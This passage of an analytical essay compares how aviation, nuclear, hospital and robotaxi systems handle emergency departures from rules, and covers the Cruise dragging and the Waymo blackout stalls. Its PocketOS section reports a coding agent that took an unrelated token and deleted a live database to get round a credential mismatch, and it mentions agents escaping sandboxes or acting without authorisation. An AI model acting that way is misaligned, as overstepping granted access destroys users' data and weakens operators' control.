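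The commander could now hold the aircraft level, but only by keeping the stick more than halfway back. The crew compared the aircraft's attitude and engine power with printed tables to confirm that the airspeed was right. They searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted the situation. Resetting two of the computers changed nothing. The crew exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who looked at the sensor readings, suspected that two were frozen, and suggested switching off one or two of the air data units. Almost an hour after the descent began, the crew switched off one unit. The computers no longer had enough data that passed their checks, so they switched to alternate law and the protection stopped. The commander could relax his pull on the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

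Pilots could already escape the descent by switching off two of the three units, but no handbook explained this. Within five weeks Airbus had published the procedure and European regulators had made it compulsory. Airbus also warned that in some conditions even pulling the stick all the way back might not stop the descent.

The crew had time to work this out because they were flying high. At 3,000 feet, a descent of 4,000 feet per minute would have left them 45 seconds, about as long as it took the commander to take over. The drone over the suburb flies lower than that and has no crew. If its operator wants a way to lift the pad rule, they have to build it, write down when to use it and practise it before the flight.

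Neither of these flights killed anyone, and the protections probably prevent some fatal accidents. At generation 3's rate, 21 million flights a year would include about 1.3 fatal loss-of-control accidents. If the comparison with runway excursions is roughly right, envelope protection prevents one such accident every two or three years. That is a good reason to keep a limit that occasionally activates when it shouldn't, but the 737 MAX crashes show that such limits could quickly do more harm than good if designers relied on a single sensor or left pilots unsure how to stop the software.

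### Überlingen

The limits discussed so far each affected one aircraft. The collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows what can happen when two crews depend on each other's response. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, published its final report in 2004.

That night a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, instructs the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft exchange signals so that they never instruct both crews to climb or both to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so it limits pilots only if they obey it.

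A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb and the freighter's issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The freighter's crew followed their TCAS command and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

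The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the freighter had held its altitude, and the devices' commands would have done so if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its device. If the freighter descended at 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds, it would lose 750 feet.

| What the Tupolev does | Vertical distance after 30 seconds |
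|---|---|
| Climbs at the same rate, as TCAS advises | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends at the same rate, as the controller says | 0 feet |

In this simplified case, following the controller is worse than doing nothing. The Tupolev's crew could not work this out because they did not know what the other aircraft's device had advised. The controller did not know either. The freighter's crew reported their descent by radio about 13 seconds before the collision, but he did not take it in.

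The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between the controller and TCAS, and they followed the controller, whose instructions had priority under their operations manual. The BFU also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew should not be treated as rule-breakers. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets had narrowly missed each other after a similar mismatch, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed its TCAS.

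The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite, and that a controller who learns a crew is following TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path. This makes crews more predictable. Engineers also improved the device's ability to reverse its command when the other aircraft moves the wrong way, which reduces the harm when a crew acts unpredictably.

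A pilot's excellent judgement can still cause a crash if another crew is counting on a different response. Departures from procedure are therefore far more dangerous when other people are relying on the pilot to follow it. Nobody outside the cockpit of flight 1549 was relying on the order of the checklist, so the captain could start the auxiliary power unit early without endangering anyone. His decision to land on the river did affect others, and he told the controller before he landed.

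The drone's decision to land on the sports field resembles the captain's if the field and the air above it are empty. If a rescue helicopter is flying low across the field because its pilot knows that drones never land there, it resembles the Tupolev crew's. The drone could reduce the risk of a collision by broadcasting that it is about to land, but only if the helicopter can receive the message and its pilot has time to turn away.

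## Incident reports from robotaxis and software agents

Independent agencies routinely investigate airline accidents, but most accounts of AI failures come from the companies involved, their customers or the press. There are detailed accounts of a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Waymo robotaxis that blocked streets during a power cut in 2025, and a coding agent that deleted a small company's database in 2026.

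### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco crossing and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for a fraction of a second, then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and filed the partly redacted findings with California regulators (Cruise, 2024).

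The car's software followed a fixed procedure after a collision. It estimated the severity from the type of object and the point of impact, then chose a way of stopping. If it had registered a frontal impact with the pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, it pulled over to the edge of the road, a manoeuvre called an "outermost lane stop".

Pulling over matters because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Engineers call the goal a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

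| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a second fallback |
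| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the pull-over rule, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. Exponent called the mistaken classification of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Without either error, the car would probably have stayed still.

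A different fallback ended the dragging. The software never recognised that someone was under the car, but the pedestrian's body held back one of the wheels, and the software classified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Without this fallback, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

The right action, an emergency stop, remained available despite the restriction, but faulty perception led the software to choose the wrong fallback. Koopman also blames the design, which let the car move by itself after hitting something it presumed to be a person. He suspects that earlier public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic encouraged engineers to make the cars clear the road quickly.

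*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) proposes that a robotaxi wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The Cruise car waited about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over.

Waiting for remote staff would have helped only if they had recognised the danger. According to interview notes in Cruise's filing, one remote worker saw the pedestrian on the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet the remote centre described the event as a minor collision. Still, waiting would have given staff time to look, and few cars would need to do it. This was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so requests for help in such cases would seldom arrive at the same time.

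Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. A human driver probably could not have reacted in time. But Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on, whereas the car drove on and dragged her. Compared with a person, the software therefore did worst in the confusion after the crash, when its designers had left it to act alone.

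### Waymo, December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis waited for people to confirm their decisions, and the waiting caused problems. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

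The software recognised most dark signals and could treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns to cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed, and stayed put until someone answered. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker advises the car but doesn't drive it.

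This worked well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed down. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stood at dark junctions and others stopped in the middle of them, forcing drivers to swerve. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and started to park its cars or call them back.

Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation itself, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo's phone line for first responders, which was supposed to help when a car got stuck, also became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

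### How a permission gate overloads

A permission gate needs few staff if requests arrive at different times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when one car meets a badly parked lorry and another meets roadworks, but in a power cut hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

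A simple model shows how quickly the delay grows. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $c$ the number of staff on duty, $s$ the time needed to answer one request, and $D$ the average time a car drives between requests. When all the staff are busy, they answer $c/s$ requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every $Ns/c$ minutes. The car spends $D$ of those minutes driving, so for each request it stands still for about

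$$W \approx \frac{Ns}{c} - D.$$

If the result is zero or negative, the staff can roughly keep up and waits stay short. The following figures are invented and assume 400 cars and 10 staff.

| Situation | Driving time between requests | Time to answer | Average stop per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 30 seconds | About half a minute |
| Power cut | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
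| Power cut, with confusing scenes that take longer to judge | 10 minutes | 1 minute | About 30 minutes |
| Power cut, with cars asking half as often | 20 minutes | 30 seconds | About a minute |

In the second row, the cars spend half their time standing still, although the staff work as fast as ever. In the third row, slower answers triple the wait. A real jam can be worse than in the model, because a stationary car may block others that already have permission to go. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and argued that someone may need to free particular cars first. That is hard in a system that handles each car independently. He added that if the power cut had taken down wireless networks, the cars could not have received any help.

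The cars detected that the signals were dark, so perception was not the main problem. The gate blocked an action that they could often perform safely, and the answer came too late. Some of the cars also stopped in live traffic while they waited, whereas a human driver who was unsure about a junction could pull over to think.

### What the number of stops means

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Several accounts, including those of SFCTA and KQED, reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 cars were in the area, an average of about two stops per car. In more than 96% of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

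Not all of these stops were due to the gate. Waymo says the total includes delays caused by traffic and by other drivers' erratic behaviour, and that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. This makes the gate hard to judge, because an unneeded confirmation is a false block for as long as the car waits. The 7,000 crossings do not show how well the gate works either, because the published figures do not include how many followed a confirmation or how often a remote worker prevented a mistake.

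### What Waymo changed and what happened next

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for confirmation, as in the last row of the table. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. KQED reported that the company told city supervisors it had also improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. From July 2026, state law also required operators to staff a line on which first responders could reach a person within 30 seconds.

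Fewer requests mean that the cars make more decisions alone. This is probably an improvement at an ordinary junction where the signals are out, but it might be worse where a police officer is directing traffic or a fire hose lies across the road, if the software treats the scene as an ordinary signal failure.

Later disruptions had other causes, so they did not test this fix. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Presidio, a San Francisco park, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waiting was harmless at first, but the cars, like the hovering drone, were using up their batteries, and some ran out of power and had to be towed.

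On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but cars still got stuck, and it paused the service around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several of the stuck cars caused traffic jams. Waymo acted earlier than it had in the blackout, and putting fewer cars on the road limits how many can get stuck. But it had not solved the underlying problem, which The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes as a stream of new situations for which the cars have no script.

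### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-hire firms use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two main accounts come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and from Railway, which hosted the database. Both had reputations to protect, and Crane had contacted lawyers. Crane and Railway agree on most of the events but disagree about who made them possible.

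According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage unit that holds a database. It searched for a token, a digital key that authorises commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

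When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But the explanation fits the events, since the agent was working on staging and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

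The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them. The rule's wording covers only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent treated the deletion as an even worse violation, as the rule's author would surely have wanted. A check in code that enforced only the literal wording would have allowed the deletion. A model can sensibly apply a written instruction to cases its author did not list, but this one did so only after the deletion.

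Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that the setup process steered users towards the broadest kind. A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but one limited to the live project might not have, because Abdelwahab does not say that such tokens can be restricted to particular operations, such as managing domains.

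Railway already kept volumes recoverable for 48 hours if they were deleted through its website's dashboard, but deletions through the programming interface were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume because of this difference on 13 April. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

Crane at first believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides confirmed the recovery.

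The agent could have stopped and asked about the credentials, but it tried to get around the mismatch, much as the agents in Boundary-Bench built workarounds when they lacked a permission. Such persistence might be valuable in an emergency, but this was not an emergency, and the agent's judgement was poor. The mistake did harm because the agent's token gave it broad access, whereas with a narrower token it would have produced an error message.

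On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that it had extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the programming interface. A delay restricts an agent less than a ban does, because the agent can still delete a volume in an emergency. A person then has two days to reverse the deletion. The delay would be a problem only if someone had to destroy data permanently and immediately.

### Would looser or tighter limits have helped?

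The incidents do not all support the same change.

| Incident | Looser limits | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | No help, because the car could already make an emergency stop | A ban on moving before a person had checked would probably have prevented the dragging |
| Waymo | Letting cars cross without confirmation would probably have prevented many stops | More confirmations would have lengthened the queue |
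| PocketOS | No help, because the agent already had too much access | A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion |

Two of the three incidents favour tighter limits, but this does not show how often tighter limits are better. The incidents are well documented because one caused a terrible injury, another brought parts of a city to a standstill, and the founder's post about the third drew millions of views.

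Cruise and Waymo both had to decide whether a car should act alone or wait for a person. Waiting would have suited Cruise's car because a collision with a pedestrian is rare and moving could be disastrous. It suited Waymo's cars less well because hundreds of them met the same fairly simple problem at once. A designer can estimate how bad a wrong move would be and how many systems might need permission at the same time without predicting the particular emergency. For example, Waymo could have tested its permission process against a sudden tenfold rise in requests even if it didn't know that a substation fire would cause one.

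### Off-script actions that prevented harm

The published accounts of these incidents contain no case in which an AI system prevented harm by doing something it wasn't programmed to do. The closest is the end of the Cruise dragging, when a response designed for a mechanical fault happened to limit a pedestrian's injuries. But that response was programmed, as are the pull-ups by the fighter jets' ground-collision system.

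Harmful departures are easier to find. Sutter's *Poll* lists several companies' reports of agents that escaped their sandboxes, acted after being told not to, or deleted live data. In 2026, laboratories also reported that agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation during tests.

This imbalance may partly reflect how often each kind of departure happens. Many AI systems, such as cars that choose among programmed responses, cannot depart from their script at all. Agents with general tools can, but most of their work is routine, so most of their departures will occur when there is no disaster to prevent.

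The way people collect reports can also leave out good outcomes. Sutter asked developers in a poll whether they had seen agents do harm, but did not ask about rescues. California's regulator counts long stops by robotaxis, so its count would omit a car that avoided one by breaking a rule. An averted accident also leaves no wreckage, injury or customer complaint to prompt an investigation.

Someone who notices an unauthorised action may still not recognise it as a rescue. If the overnight agent on the shop's website had managed to switch off the double-charging feature, the owner would have woken to an unapproved change and a few hours of lost sales. To learn that the change had prevented thousands of false charges, the owner would have had to work out what would have happened without it. Waymo's remark about its stops describes a simpler version of this problem. Even with a log of each stop,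 the company could not always tell whether the help had been necessary.

Companies also have reason to keep quiet about helpful breaches, because publicising one means admitting that their limits failed to hold, which could worry customers and regulators. Even serious harm can go unmentioned. By the morning after the Cruise crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, according to the law firm's report in Cruise's filing. Staff played or tried to play the full video to regulators, but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings and nobody pointed out the dragging. Koopman notes that the company's first two written reports to the federal safety regulator also left it out. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead.

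Because of these obstacles, a lack of documented rescues would be only weak evidence that they do not happen. Suppose that off-script actions prevented ten serious accidents in a year, and that each had a 5% chance of leading to a published investigation. The chance that none would appear in the record is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

With 100 such rescues, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. Finding none in a thorough search would therefore be strong evidence that they are not common, but hardly any evidence against a few occurring each year. The 5% is a guess, and if the true figure is lower, finding none would be even weaker evidence.

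## Rules that allow departures from procedure, and how departures turn out

AI developers have hardly any documented rescues to learn from, but people in older high-risk jobs have been departing from procedure in emergencies for decades, often with legal permission. Aviation, nuclear power and hospitals all restrict what trained staff may do, but they also decide in advance who may ignore a restriction, on what grounds, and who checks the decision afterwards.

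### A pilot's emergency authority

In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any rule in Part 91 of the US aviation regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency" (section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, eCFR). Part 91 covers matters such as minimum altitudes, right of way and air traffic clearances. The pilot doesn't need anyone's approval to deviate, and must send the regulator a written report only if it requests one.

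The permission is broad, but it covers only what the emergency requires. A pilot with a failing engine may turn back to the airport without waiting for clearance, but may not fly low over a beach on the way unless the emergency requires it. Section 91.3 also makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, so the person allowed to break the rules also answers for the result, and is usually on board.

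The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) also requires a pilot who uses emergency authority to depart from an air traffic clearance to tell the controller as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The controller, who was expecting the pilot to follow the original clearance, can then keep other aircraft out of the way.

### Departing from a nuclear licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US nuclear plants, used to allow no exceptions to the technical specifications in each plant's licence. These limit quantities such as pressure and prescribe many operating procedures. Engineers derive the specifications from the normal and accident conditions they analyse during licensing.

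In a proposal to add an exception, NRC (1982) gave an example from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators needed to isolate the accumulators, tanks that use nitrogen pressure to push water into the reactor, because otherwise nitrogen could have entered the core. The specifications prohibited this while pressure in the cooling system was high, as it still was. The ban ruled out a protective action because nobody had foreseen such an emergency, though the agency does not say that the ban caused the accident.

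The proposal describes other ways a good procedure can become a bad one. Several failures at once can make two procedures conflict. An accident can unfold differently from the one the procedure's author planned for. Even a routine equipment test can do harm if it falls due during an emergency, because it distracts the crew or takes equipment out of use when they need it.

The agency adopted the exception in 1983 as section 50.54(x) of its regulations. A plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and if no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". Operators therefore have to consider the permitted actions first, which the pilot's rule does not explicitly require, but they don't have to prove that every permitted action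 would fail.

Under Section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The plant must then report any departure from its technical specifications to the agency as soon as practical and within one hour, according to eCFR.

A review group set up after Three Mile Island recommended that the most senior available people from both the plant and the regulator, the NRC, agree to any departure from procedure. The NRC declined to require its own staff's agreement because an emergency might leave no time for it, the staff on site might not be qualified to judge, and their approval would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. The same objections apply to an AI company whose remote staff must approve an action they barely understand. Their approval lets the company point to a human decision, but it may not make the decision any better.

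One commissioner, Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide on departures because ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the specifications. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft guidance document, instead gives the decision to someone higher in the chain of command if one is available. That person needs neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. This keeps the chain of command clear, but the person who decides may know less about why the limit exists than the person who would have decided if no one more senior had been available.

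The agency reviews each departure afterwards. It said it might sometimes disagree with an operator's choice, but would take enforcement action only if the choice was unreasonable in the circumstances. It also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on which situations qualified and no standards for deciding whom to punish, and asked the public for suggestions.

### How crews cope when no checklist fits

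Permission to depart from a procedure helps only if people can find something better to do. In *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) compared emergencies that fitted a checklist with those that did not, using 107 reports that pilots sent to a voluntary US safety database between January 1999 and July 2000. A "textbook" emergency generally involved a single fault that crews had practised in a simulator and that had a good checklist.

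| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 |
| Not textbook | 6 | 79 |

The reports describe good handling in 86% of the textbook emergencies and 7% of the others. Neither figure is a rate for aviation as a whole, because pilots mostly file a report when something has gone wrong, as Burian and colleagues point out. However, this bias alone does not explain the gap. The odds of good handling were higher in textbook emergencies by a factor of

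$$\frac{19/3}{6/79} \approx 83,$$

and this ratio stays the same if pilots are more likely to report bad handling, as long as they are equally so for both types. Suppose they report badly handled emergencies ten times as often as well-handled ones. The true shares of good handling would then be about 98% and 43%, which is still a large difference.

A more serious problem is that the two classifications overlap. An emergency counted as textbook partly because it had a good checklist, and it counted as badly handled if there was a problem with the crew's response, other people's response, or the materials the crew had to use. A missing or confusing checklist could therefore put a report in the bottom right of the table, as both non-textbook and badly handled, even if the pilots flew well. The table also combines crews that followed a procedure with crews that abandoned one, so it cannot show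 which did better.

Individual reports show that both choices can go wrong. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) describes a crew that lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and tried to use a checklist written for the same fault in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot pointed out that following the Boeing 757's smoke checklist on the ground can cause overheating, because doing so switches off a fan that cools electrical equipment when the aircraft is on the ground. One pilot whose landing gear would not extend went through the same procedure six times in a row.

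Other crews skipped steps on purpose. One crew put on oxygen masks but not smoke goggles. They turned out not to need the goggles, so the departure was harmless, but they could not have known that in advance. They also complained that they had been trained to put the mask on first, although the goggles have to go on before it.

In an extreme emergency, a crew may have to depart from procedure for lack of time. In April 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. One of them told Burian and colleagues that she had time to consult the written emergency checklists only twice.

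Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on faults that pilots practise regularly, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. When a fault arrived as it did in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When the same fault arrived unexpectedly, they took longer and their responses varied much more. The pilots had procedures to follow, so the study measures the effect of surprise rather than skill at improvising.

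Stress explains part of the difficulty. Burian and colleagues cite research showing that people under stress attend to fewer cues and can keep less information in mind, while well-practised physical skills hold up better. Most pilots have also never practised using their legal authority to depart from procedure, because simulator sessions rarely include an emergency with no checklist or one in which the checklist fails.

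An AI agent can have the same gap in its training. For example, the reward of shielded agents fell when researchers changed their permitted actions.

### Authority used too late or not at all

Pilots sometimes invoke emergency authority only after they have broken a rule. In one report that Burian and Barshi reviewed, an aircraft's wing anti-icing system failed and the crew diverted to Chicago. The pilot learned after landing that the airport was not an approved alternate, and wrote that the diversion might therefore count as using emergency authority. The diversion may well have been sensible, but the pilot chose it without weighing the emergency against the rule.

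Other pilots had good grounds to use their authority and did not. One crew lost both generators, and with them the autopilot and main instruments, and could not turn to the heading the controller had assigned, but saw no need to declare an emergency. Another crew was already dealing with an emergency when a controller told them to fly a full circle so that other aircraft could keep their distance. The pilot thought this unacceptable but complied.

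Fear of the consequences is one reason people don't depart from procedure. A pilot quoted by Burian and colleagues wrote that if an engine had really been on fire, they might have been reluctant to shut it down for fear of being punished for delaying customers. The nuclear regulator saw the same reluctance among plant operators before 1983. Strict review therefore deters some departures that would have prevented harm, along with some that would have been unjustified. This is a good argument for judging a departure by what the person knew at the time.

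AI developers face a version of this choice when they train a model. If they penalise every departure equally, the model may learn never to use an emergency exception, just as heavy collision penalties taught some learning agents to stay away from the goal. But if they reward every departure that turns out well, the model may learn to take unjustified risks.

### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Many hospitals limit which patient records staff can open, for example to those of patients on their own ward. A doctor treating an unconscious stranger may need a record outside that limit. *Break-glass access*, named after the glass pane over a fire alarm, lets the doctor open the record immediately after giving a reason. The software logs the access for later review.

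Røstad and Edsberg examined this kind of access in the logs of a Norwegian hospital record system in 2006. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. No one could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was enormous and most of the reasons staff typed were uninformative or meaningless. We cannot tell from one system in 2006 how common the problem is in hospitals now, but the way it develops does not depend on the software's age.

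Access rules based on wards and job titles don't always fit ordinary work, because patients move, staff cover for absent colleagues, and specialists advise on cases elsewhere in the building. Each time, using the exception is the quickest way to get the record, and nothing bad happens. Typing a reason becomes a habit, and staff enter a full stop because it is quicker than writing a sentence. Soon the log contains so many legitimate entries that a nurse looking up a neighbour no longer stands out.

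Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 hospital staff each use the exception twice a week and an auditor needs five minutes to review each use. Reviewing every use would take about 167 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. If the hospital instead reviews a random 5% and one use in a thousand is improper, auditors will see an improper use about once every ten weeks, and they will still have to recognise it.

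An audit of this size can deter repeated misuse better than it deters a single lapse. If someone opens one forbidden record, there is a 5% chance that a reviewer will look at it. If they open ten, the chance that a reviewer will look at one or more of them is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

The log also helps show which restrictions are wrong. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the informative reasons as a starting point for giving staff the access they regularly need without an exception. If that removed 90% of the uses in the example, one person could review all of the remaining 200 a week in about 17 hours. The NRC built a similar principle into its rule from the start, as the exception is not meant for situations in which the plant has time to get its licence amended.

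Audits would affect an AI agent differently from a nurse, who may behave well because an audit could end their career. An agent has no career to lose, but its operator can withdraw its permissions and its developer can use the audit to retrain the model. Thousands of copies of one model may be running, so a reviewer who finds a fault in one copy's behaviour has probably found it in many. The same fault can also do damage in many places before anyone reads the first log.

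### Who may override an AI system's limits

Where existing law allows departures from its rules, it mostly gives that authority to a person. The US rules for small drones contain nearly the same clause as the rules for pilots, according to eCFR's *In-flight emergency*. The clause lets the remote pilot in command, but not the drone's software, deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations to the extent the emergency requires. The pilot must report the deviation if asked.

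If these rules applied to the delivery drone that lost a motor, its remote pilot could break any of them that prevented it from landing on the sports field. The software would still block the landing unless the operator had also built the exception into the controls.

The rules for nuclear plants licensed under the newer Part 53 separate a machine's authority from a person's more clearly, letting a machine act alone to be more cautious but not to go beyond the plant's limits. For plants that adjust their output to follow electricity demand, eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows an automated system to be the safeguard that refuses a demand when meeting it could threaten safe operation. Departing from the licence in an emergency still requires a qualified person's approval beforehand.

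That division works well as long as refusing is the safe choice. Refusing to raise a reactor's power is usually safe, but refusing to land a damaged drone is not.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also focuses on human authority. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes disregarding, overriding or reversing a system's output and stopping the system in a safe state. It does not give the system the power to set aside its own limits. Because the state must be safe, designers must at least consider what stopping would do. Switching off the motors of an aircraft in flight, for example, would not meet the requirement.

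Vehicle rules let the machine do a little more on its own, because a collision can happen before anyone responds. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, has the system brake or swerve when a collision is imminent, though the driver can override it by steering. The manufacturer designs and tests this manoeuvre beforehand, so it is a planned fallback rather than improvisation. California also gives some authority to emergency officials outside the vehicle. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, they can tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly.

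### Designs for an emergency exit

These precedents suggest several ways to let an AI system past its normal limits.

| Design | Speed | Who reviews it | Can someone undo a mistake? | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves first | Seconds to hours, and slowest when many systems ask at once | The operator, before the action | Depends on the action | Good if the operator is alert and understands the limit |
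| An automated checker approves first | Usually seconds | A separate model or program, before the action | Depends on the action | Good against persuasion, but the checker may lack the evidence |
| Sensors unlock a prepared response | Almost immediate | Engineers, before deployment | Depends on the response | Good if the agent and outsiders cannot fake the trigger |
| The agent acts, then reports | Immediate | A person, afterwards | Depends on the action | Poor, unless uses are rare and someone reads every report |
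| The agent acts alone, but only in ways that someone can reverse | Immediate | A person, while reversal is still possible | Yes | Fair, because an attacker can cause disruption but little lasting damage |

The last design would suit the online shop whose new feature charges customers twice. The agent could switch the feature off overnight and notify the engineer, who could switch it back on in the morning. If the alarm were false, the shop would lose a few hours of sales. The shop would have no reason to let the agent delete the payment database, because that would not stop the charges any better than switching off the feature, and the database might be impossible to restore.

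Designers have to consider whether the effects of an action can be reversed, as well as the command itself. An engineer can restart a server in a minute, but if the server was running a hospital's alarm system, nobody can reverse what happened during that minute.

The drone has little time and no reversible action, so a prepared response fits it best. If the motor sensors report a failure and the cameras show clear ground below, the software could unlock a landing outside the marked pads. Engineers would have to foresee that the drone might need to land somewhere unapproved, but not that it would need this particular field. A radio message claiming an emergency should not be enough to unlock the landing, since anyone with a transmitter could send one.

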